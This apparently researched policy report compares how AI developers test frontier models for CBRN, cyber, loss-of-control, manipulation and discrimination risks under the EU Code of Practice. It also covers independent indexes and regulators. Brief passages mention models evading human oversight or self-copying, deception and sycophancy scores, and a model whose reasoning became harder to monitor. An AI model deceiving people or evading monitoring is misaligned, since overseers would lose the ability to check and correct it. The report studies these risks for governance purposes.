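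The result could still depend on how the tester words the task. When Emmerson and colleagues counted the worst response to each test item instead of the average across different wordings and situations, models' safety scores dropped by 14 to 37 points. A developer that reported one average for recruitment could likewise miss a serious bias in one language, or against applicants for one kind of job.

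The process stalls when developers have to set a threshold for an acceptable gap. If people from group B sent 10 million applications a year through the software, a one-point gap would mean 100,000 fewer interviews for them. Yet under their traditional rule of thumb for a single employer, US regulators flag a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, and here the figure is 97%. Comparing the model with human recruiters doesn't settle the threshold either. If recruiters showed a three-point gap, the model would reduce discrimination overall but still treat some applicants unfairly because of their ethnicity. More test data can't show whether that is acceptable, because it is a question about rights.

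The decision is also harder than in biology, where a developer can block dangerous requests or limit them to vetted users. A request to rank CVs is legitimate, and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of answers. Retraining the model might reduce the gap for one group and widen it for another.

The developer can still set a criterion for this kind of risk, and it needn't be a capability tier. For example, a developer could commit to selling the model for recruitment only to companies that check their results by ethnic group and share them. It could then suspend that use if the gap between groups exceeded an agreed figure. Someone would still have to choose the figure, but it would apply to decisions about real applicants.

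Much of the useful evidence would therefore come after release. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include regular discussions with affected groups, anonymous reporting channels and support for independent research. The Code also suggests interviewing people who have faced discrimination and reviewing past incidents, which a developer could do before release. These methods are slower than a benchmark, and monitoring after release lets some harm occur first. That is easier to justify for a bias that the developer can correct than for a pathogen. But Hacker and colleagues point out that updating the model later can't undo the effects on people it has already excluded.

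### Does other EU law cover these risks?

A developer could reply that other laws already cover many of these risks. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and sets the strictest rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

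This is a good argument for the risks that depend on how a company runs its service. The DSA names these harms, and a company can't exclude one by showing that older technology causes it too. The DSA also requires independent audits and gives approved researchers a right to request data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using that right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. Researchers could make similar requests about ChatGPT.

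Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses this overlap. It says that when a very large platform or search engine includes a model, regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the DSA assessment covers the model and the platform together, because a platform can spread a model's errors to millions of people.

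The DSA also has gaps. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but many conversations with it involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess, but they call the question open. The answer matters for public mental health because emotional dependence is more likely to develop in long personal conversations than in web searches. The DSA's list of risks also sets no numerical thresholds, so OpenAI would again have to decide how much harm to users' well-being is too much.

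These DSA rules would not cover the recruitment software, since it is neither an online platform nor a search engine. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including software for selecting job applicants, but Xinhua reports that the EU has postponed rules of this kind until December 2027. Until then, applicants can still rely on ordinary anti-discrimination law, though they would first have to suspect a bias that may be visible only across thousands of applications.

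## How much does testing differ between developers, and what do independent reviews find?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about their tests than other developers, so comparing only those three makes the industry look more thorough than it is. Meta also tests against thresholds, but it doesn't treat manipulation as a separate risk. xAI publishes scores without tying them to a release decision. Mistral and DeepSeek had published nothing on any of the four specified risks for their leading models by June 2026.

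### The developers side by side

Most entries below for developers outside the leading three come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers what nine companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026. The rest come from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's model card for Grok 4.6. "Nothing recorded" means the institute found no test or discussion of the risk for that model. A dash means the index doesn't collect this information.

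| Developer | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Open-ended categories | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested against a threshold (biological and chemical) | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold (AI research) | Tested against a threshold | Tested without a threshold | System cards, mainly for Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI | Tested against a threshold (biological) | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold (AI research) | Described only | Tested without a threshold | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards; governance framework; 2025 wellbeing results |
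| Google DeepMind | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold | Tested without a threshold (extremism, harm to democracy) | Gemini 3.1 Pro model card; Gemini 3 Pro safety report |
| Meta | Tested against a threshold (biological and chemical) | Tested against a threshold | Tested against a threshold | Nothing recorded | Described only | Muse Spark safety report; framework |
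| Microsoft | Described only | Described only | Described only | Described only | Described only | Framework |
| xAI | Tested without a threshold (biological and chemical) | Tested without a threshold | Tested without a threshold | Tested without a threshold | Tested without a threshold (mental health) | Grok 4.1 card; Grok 4.6 card for mental health |
| Z.ai | Nothing recorded | Tested without a threshold | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | — | GLM-5 technical report |
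| DeepSeek | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | — | Index entry for V4 |
| Mistral | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | Nothing recorded | — | Index entry for Large 3 |

Microsoft's row rests on its framework alone, so a model card with test results could move it up.

None of the developers has a threshold for an open-ended category. Among the specified risks, developers differ most in how they treat manipulation. The Code may explain part of this, because Microsoft and xAI accepted its safety chapter and list all four specified risks in their frameworks, while Meta refused to sign and lists only three. But signing doesn't guarantee a test, since OpenAI also signed and has no manipulation tier.

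### Meta works backwards from catastrophes

Meta begins with a set of catastrophic outcomes. For each one, it works with experts to write threat scenarios that distinguish between high-skill and low-skill attackers. It also identifies the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. Meta rates a model's risk by how far it would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. It also runs its tests on a "reference class" of comparable models, which helps readers see whether a result is unusual.

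Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Meta judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It rated cyber risk as moderate and loss of control as moderate or lower, since the model couldn't sustain the long, creative work that AI research requires. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same precautionary reasoning for biology.

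Outsiders can't confirm that Meta set all these thresholds before it saw the results. Meta announced the revised framework and the Muse Spark report together, and the section on loss of control was new.

Meta tested one form of manipulation, social engineering, as part of its cyber risk assessment. In social engineering, an attacker tricks people into giving up access or money. Meta concluded that Muse Spark wouldn't materially change large-scale fraud. The test doesn't cover political propaganda or a chatbot's gradual influence on an official. In its framework, Meta also identifies possible catastrophic outcomes that it can't measure without more research, so it has at least documented some of the risks it hasn't tested.

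### Microsoft screens with general benchmarks

Microsoft assesses its most advanced models in two stages, starting with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. To avoid the saturation seen in cyber tests, each benchmark must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft runs this screening several times during training, again before deployment, and at least every six months.

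Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to the second stage, where Microsoft looks for dangerous capabilities and assigns risk ratings. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards, and Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

This screening saves effort on weaker models, but it suits some risks better than others. A model that is poor at science and programming probably can't help much with a novel pathogen or a sophisticated cyberattack. It might still be very persuasive, and testing the general abilities on Microsoft's list doesn't measure that. Microsoft intends to move towards more direct tests as those tests mature.

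Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its baseline therefore rises whenever someone releases a stronger open model, whereas OpenAI's CBRN baseline is fixed at 2021.

Bias and discrimination fall outside the framework. Microsoft argues that these risks depend heavily on how people use a model and on local laws and norms, so it handles them through its wider governance programme. It also expects the businesses that build on its models to do some of the testing. In the earlier recruitment example, the software company would do part of this work. It knows how employers use the product but can't retrain the underlying model as easily as Microsoft can.

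### xAI lists more risks but gives fewer numbers

In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) covered two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control, and said it was setting out quantitative thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) covers all four specified risks. It refers to risk tiers, but its sections on assessing and accepting risk give no figures for them and name no benchmarks. The public now has less to check, although xAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

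The new framework also treats the Code's open-ended categories mainly as harms that the four specified risks can cause. A cyberattack on a hospital, for instance, would affect public health. This approach would miss discrimination by a hiring model, because none of the four risks causes it. xAI commits to compiling a broader list of risks but doesn't say what is on it.

For Grok 4.1, xAI published scores on biology, chemistry, cyber tasks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The Future of Life Institute found no assigned risk tier and no tests of AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then gave harmful manipulation its own section, alongside CBRN and cyber offence. The later Grok 4.6 card lists mental health among its safety topics but doesn't name manipulation or loss of control, though a topic called "behaviors" may cover parts of both. These changes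 make it difficult to track a risk across models.

### Developers without a public framework

Amazon, Cohere and Nvidia are among the 12 developers in METR's comparison of published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found no framework at Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Mistral is the surprising case because it signed the whole Code. It could still be complying with the safety chapter without publishing anything about these risks.

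Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the software-flaw test that Anthropic has dropped. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's ability and didn't connect it to risk. It could have been evidence in a risk assessment if Z.ai had said what score would worry it.

Chinese developers also face different rules. According to the institute, China has no binding national regulation that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities, but its only specific evaluation requirement concerns help with cyberattacks.

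### How specific are the frameworks?

Reviewers have tried to measure how much companies commit to in their published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

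They also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low maximum score for analysis and evaluation is the most important result here, because this part covers turning a risk into measurable thresholds. Even a company that followed the best available practice on every criterion would score only 39%. Copying competitors could therefore greatly improve a company's weak governance but would do much less to fix vague thresholds.

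Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, much as the Code uses "significantly". Most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. That matters for the Code's open-ended categories, where developers have to identify the risks themselves.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific, without a clear explanation. Revisions can be reasonable when a test turns out to be poor, but unless the company explains each change, outsiders can't tell a reasonable revision from a loosening of standards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar concern in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

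The percentages depend on a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment appeared in a document, not whether the company kept it, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework without running any new tests.

### Grades from a panel of experts

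The Future of Life Institute looks at what companies have done as well as what they have promised. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, the area closest to testing. One reviewer complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies didn't discuss how they chose which risks to assess. This supports the concern about open-ended categories, because without that explanation readers can't tell what a company left out or why.

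The reviewers found three gaps at nearly every company:

- No company had published a human uplift trial for the flagship model that the institute assessed. Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical biology.
- Almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testers also received payment from the developer.
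- Companies disclosed little about testing before they used a model internally. OpenAI said outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The July incidents make the last gap look more serious.

The index's entry for xAI describes Grok 4.1, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. xAI's grade therefore doesn't reflect its separate assessment of manipulation. The index also isn't fully independent of SaferAI's study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks. Both reviews criticise vague thresholds, but those criticisms are partly based on the same work.

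### Testing the models instead of the documents

Emmerson and colleagues test the models directly instead of relying on companies' descriptions. Their index for EuroSafeAI uses 1,188 questions and tasks from public benchmarks, grouped under the four specified risks. A high score means a model behaved safely, for example by refusing a harmful request.

The evaluators give each model the original question, then reword it, change its tone or framing, and ask the model to reconsider. They also place the request in a realistic situation with invented documents and pressure to complete the task. Answers to the original questions don't count towards the final score, because the models may have seen those questions in training.

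Placing the original requests in realistic work settings changed some scores considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 to 51.5, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.8 to 90.7. A developer that tested only with short, direct questions could overestimate one model's safety and underestimate another's.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, 73.7 and 72.4. When the researchers counted only the worst answer to each item, the scores fell to 53.3 and 35.8. Of the 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 lost the fewest points and Llama 3.1 8B lost the most.

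Part of each drop is simple arithmetic. A model that gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, at random, would score 90% on average, but it would get through five versions of a question without an unsafe answer only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a model has a particular weakness. The worst answer is still the more useful figure for misuse, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

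Users of the dashboard can also take a model's capability into account. With s for the safety score, c for a general capability score out of 100 and w for the weight on capability, the formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, while a weaker one has 60 and 20. With no weight on capability, the strong model ranks higher. With equal weight (w = 0.5), it scores about 57 and the weaker model about 69. Neither ranking is wrong, since the first measures how models behave and the second also reflects how much harm a misbehaving model might do.

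### Why the rankings disagree

The two indexes agree on the top two companies and the bottom two, but differ widely on several of the others.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall (0 to 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | Emmerson and colleagues (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 67.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 50.9 |
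| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 33.9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | 48.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 31.6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 17.9 |

xAI and Z.ai do much better when researchers test their models than when experts grade their safety practices. A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests without publishing much about its risk assessment. The reverse is also possible, but Meta isn't a good example of it. Its score from Emmerson and colleagues comes from two Llama models, while the Future of Life Institute examined the risk assessment for Muse Spark.

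The choice of models also limits the results for other companies. Anthropic's score comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, not from the Mythos models that came closest to the company's higher thresholds. The index also tests models with their refusal training intact, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do after removing it.

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded many of the answers, and their makers took the top two places, so the grading could have biased the results. The researchers compared a sample of about 95 grades with grades from two people and found that the AI judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. That makes a large bias less likely, although the sample is small.

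Manipulation was the worst of the four risks for seven of the nine companies, but it was the hardest to test. A person checked 16 manipulation requests that the researchers had reworded or changed in tone, and only half still tested the same harm as the original.

### Public benchmarks have the opposite bias

Developers could try to save money by using public benchmarks for their risk assessments. *Bench-2-CoP* examined how well six of these benchmarks matched the Code's lists of model capabilities and propensities. The researchers used an AI judge to classify 194,955 questions and prepared 597 human-labelled examples to check its classifications.

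On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

The percentages depend on how the judge interpreted each question. About 30% of the collection came from a benchmark designed to measure social bias, yet bias wasn't one of the two main categories. Averaging across benchmarks also affects the result, since they range from 790 to 115,700 questions.

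The researchers found no questions on loss of control, but they had chosen well-known tests of knowledge, common sense, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, none of which was designed to measure it. Their result shows that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements with these tests alone, not that no suitable test exists. Emmerson and colleagues found some public benchmarks for loss of control, though fewer than 5% of the answers graded by both of their AI judges concerned that risk.

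Developers' own tests emphasise different risks from public benchmarks. The leading companies set thresholds for biology, cyber offence and automated AI research, but not for bias or harm to users' wellbeing, which they also test for. Public benchmarks could fill part of the gap on bias, but combining them with developers' tests would do little to cover manipulation. *Bench-2-CoP*'s results suggest that general benchmarks contain almost no questions about manipulation, assuming its two dominant categories account for nearly all the relevant questions.

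### What reviewers can't see

None of these reviews could use the confidential Model Reports. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. A company that tests carefully in private could therefore get a failing grade, and a company whose published tests are less reliable than they appear could get a good one.

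Testing models directly avoids some of this uncertainty, but readers can still assume a score shows more than it does. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the displayed score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't show.

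## Why do some categories get tests while others get statements?

At least five reasons could explain why a developer would set a threshold for biological weapons but not for biased hiring. The harm from biological weapons may be more severe, or easier to measure. Developers may have started testing for it before any law required them to. A threshold can also delay a release, so companies may avoid setting one unless they have to. Finally, monitoring or product rules may suit some harms better than a test before release.

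None of these factors explains the whole pattern. Severity and history mostly explain which risks developers considered first, and measurability mostly explains which ones have published scores. The Code's minimum requirements help explain why discrimination still has no threshold. The table gives rough answers for six risks, and its last column covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Risk | Could one event kill many people? | Can testers check the answers? | In OpenAI's first framework? | In SB 53? | Can a developer limit the harm after release? | Current treatment |
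|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Tested against a threshold |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Hardly, without classified information | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Tested against a threshold by Google only |
| Cyber offence | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part | Partly | Tested against a threshold |
| Loss of control | Possibly | Only indirectly | Yes, as autonomy | Yes | Perhaps not | Tested against a threshold, mainly for AI research |
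| Harmful manipulation | Unlikely | Partly | Yes, as persuasion | No | Often | Tested against a threshold by Anthropic and Google; described only by OpenAI |
| Discrimination | No | Yes | No | No | Often | No threshold |

The last column shows only what the companies have published. A company may be concerned about a risk even if it has published no threshold for it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic covers only catastrophic risks but says that other risks matter too and that it addresses them through its usage policy and research on societal impacts. Companies may also test more than they report, or do less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

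### Severity

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they put the worst harms first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy is about existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If severity alone decided how companies evaluate risks, the deadliest risks would get the most testing, and a company that lowered the severity it required would set thresholds for more risks.

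Biological weapons fit this prediction, but nuclear weapons don't. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI judged that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, yet it moved both from its tracked categories, which have thresholds, to its research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI's later framework for regulators doesn't fit well either. Its examples of severe harm start at just over 50 deaths instead of thousands, yet its upper two tiers for CBRN and cyber closely follow the thresholds OpenAI had written with thousands of deaths in mind. The lower bar didn't lead to a threshold for manipulation or any of the open-ended categories.

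Anthropic's treatment of cyber offence is harder to explain. Its voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyber. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls this omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. The compliance framework Anthropic wrote for regulators does have tiers for cyber skills, and Anthropic tests against them.

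### Measurability

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about in the same way with existing tools), and either instantaneous or irremediable. To be measurable, a risk needs tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI describes its tracked categories as areas where it already has "mature evaluations".

Other developers use similar reasoning. Anthropic thinks that automated research could be dangerous in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as in AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Cohere, a smaller developer, excludes nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considers the methods for studying them immature. How measurable a risk is therefore explains the lack of nuclear testing better than how severe it is.

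This explanation fits cyber offence best and discrimination worst. Cyber offence tests can be scored automatically. The CV comparison in the recruitment example would also take little effort to run, but none of the leading developers has set a limit on the gap between groups.

Developers set thresholds for loss of control even though they can test for it only indirectly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. Developers may therefore set thresholds for risks they can't measure well while leaving more measurable risks without them.

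### What Anthropic learned from its thresholds

Anthropic's experience suggests that even biological risk is harder to measure than the thresholds imply. The company built its 2023 policy on "if-then" commitments to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act.

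Anthropic (2026) reported in February that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, and that it had found its stricter safeguards for chemical and biological weapons feasible. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

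Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The company had applied the safeguards as a precaution. It acknowledged that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

AI research raised the same difficulty. That month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its research threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In August, it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests no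 longer captured increases in capability.

These admissions weaken the case for waiting for better tests before setting a manipulation threshold. If Anthropic had waited for a conclusive biology test, it still wouldn't have a biology threshold. It set one early and treated doubt as a reason for caution. Similar caution about manipulation would probably inconvenience more users, since far more people want help with persuasive writing than with virology, but that objection is separate from whether manipulation can be measured well.

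### History

The voluntary frameworks came before the laws and covered much the same risks. METR introduced the idea in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and METR listed the risks that each one covered. Eleven included biological or chemical weapons, and eleven included cyberattacks or malware. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia included manipulation, and only Cohere and Nvidia included discrimination. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver, so neither company that listed discrimination had a threshold for it.

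Lawmakers then drew on these frameworks. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it formalised practices that responsible developers already followed. OpenAI's framework for regulators applies parts of its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Developers are still trying to influence which risks the law covers. Anthropic has proposed legislation that would prioritise biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the same four categories, which don't include manipulation or discrimination.

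History doesn't explain how developers treat manipulation, though. In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy, and graded each on a scale from low to critical. Despite this early start, it dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying that the category didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

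Google and Anthropic announced their manipulation thresholds only after the final Code made manipulation a specified risk that July. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced both companies.

### Legal and commercial incentives

A threshold can force the company that sets it to stop or delay its own work. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A poor score on a test of bias or emotional reliance wouldn't trigger such a requirement.

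Precise promises also carry legal risk, because it is easier to show that a company missed a stated number than that it failed to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

xAI's framework shows how awkward a number can become. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. This doesn't reveal why xAI removed them, but keeping them would have forced the company to explain what it was doing about a model already on the market.

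If these incentives were decisive, developers would set thresholds only where the law required them. Discrimination fits this pattern, because the Code requires tiers only for the four specified risks and no leading developer has gone beyond that requirement. SB 53's omission of manipulation may also have mattered, since Anthropic left manipulation out when it first announced its framework for complying with that law.

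Incentives can't explain why companies set thresholds for biological weapons and cyber offence when no law required them to, since those thresholds could delay their most profitable products. They also can't explain why OpenAI has published no manipulation tiers when Anthropic and Google, which signed the same Code, have. Legal risk may influence how precisely companies word their thresholds more than which risks they choose.

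### Suitability

OpenAI's last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, partly reflects the idea that some risks don't need a test before release. Companies can often notice and correct discrimination and some manipulation in time. When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, it pointed to other measures, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and work on ways to show where AI-made content comes from.

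This explanation would be more convincing if developers monitored only the risks they don't test, but monitoring can also supplement tests. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described cases it had disrupted in seven areas. The areas included influence operations, surveillance and fraud, as well as cyber operations and biological misuse, both of which Anthropic tests against thresholds.

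Monitoring also provides little evidence about a model that few people have used. Only one case in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models, and in that case someone trained another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't a representative sample, and they can't show what an influence operation could do with a newer model.

A better reason for treating discrimination differently is that much of the useful evidence comes from real use. That affects when a developer should measure the harm, but the developer could still commit in advance to a limit on it.

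### Who decides what counts as safe?

Whichever explanation is right, the developer makes most of these choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers help define the terms regulators judge them by, and that they present value judgements as technical methods. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers, which risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. She considers the decision defensible, but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical one.

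Her second example involves a more difficult trade-off. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Better experiments could measure how much monitoring ability OpenAI had lost, but they couldn't determine how much loss it should accept.

A developer can redefine its own terms, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, defined a dramatic acceleration as AI progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be twice the fastest rate the company had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The wording also changed, from whether the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration to whether this "seems likely".

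Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them after it had begun to find it difficult to rule out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold. They may still be improvements, since a recorded rate of progress is easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic also lowered its threshold for novel weapons, reducing the required harm from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, although it also rewrote the description of what the model must be able to do.

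Developers have a reasonable case against fixed metrics. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it has found fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". It wants legislation that doesn't lock in particular technical methods. If a metric is chosen too early, a model might pass an official test that measures the wrong thing and give false assurance.

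Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that its evaluations in one area hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. If a law had required the same buffer, companies would have had to certify something they couldn't measure.

This reply is a valid objection to fixed scores, but Martino Lena isn't asking for them. She also thinks fixed standards may be the wrong target in such a fast-moving field. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make value judgements, so that they have to disclose and explain each one. A company can explain why it has no threshold for a risk without inventing a metric.

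Few companies have explained why they cover some risks and not others. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 frameworks they reviewed covered two to four areas of risk, mostly without explaining the selection. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't show how the excluded categories failed to meet them. Anthropic's policy now requires its Risk Reports to state how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess, but the requirement doesn't cover harms it considers less than catastrophic.

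Anthropic agrees with its critics that developers shouldn't have the final word. It says that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. But GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

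## What have regulators done to make the categories more specific?

The AI Office has so far made the Code's categories more specific without setting any pass marks. It has advised developers on designing tests, started to define who counts as an independent tester, and asked companies for evidence. Since August 2026, it has also been able to test models itself. It could take over some of the judgements that developers now make about their own models.

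### Guidance for signatories

The Office meets with signatories in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. In March 2026, it told them that an evaluation should measure a property on a path to harm, in a setting that matches the risk scenario. Some published tests don't do this. Anthropic's higher cyber tier covers running whole operations, but the capability tests in its Mythos 5.1 card cover flaws in individual programs. OpenAI relies on biology tests to rate the risk from chemical weapons.

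At the same meeting, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, proposed sorting manipulation scenarios by how people are exposed to the model. Testing whether a model manipulates someone who confides in it for months requires a different test from testing whether it manipulates someone who reads posts by fake accounts without ever learning that a model wrote them. Google DeepMind's experiments with conversations and Anthropic's simulated campaigns would probably fall into different groups, so a good result on one couldn't replace a result on the other. But sorting the scenarios doesn't determine how much manipulation is too much.

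Participants at the meeting also discussed pooling forecasts of when models will reach developers' thresholds. A pooled forecast would depend less on any one company's optimism, but it works only if all the companies are predicting the same event, and at the moment they wouldn't be. A model can reach OpenAI's tier 2 for cyber offence by automating attacks with known techniques, whereas Anthropic's Tier 2 also requires novel offensive capabilities. Companies would first have to agree on common definitions, which might be more useful than the forecasts.

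In July, the taskforce turned to "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. CADE reports that the Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

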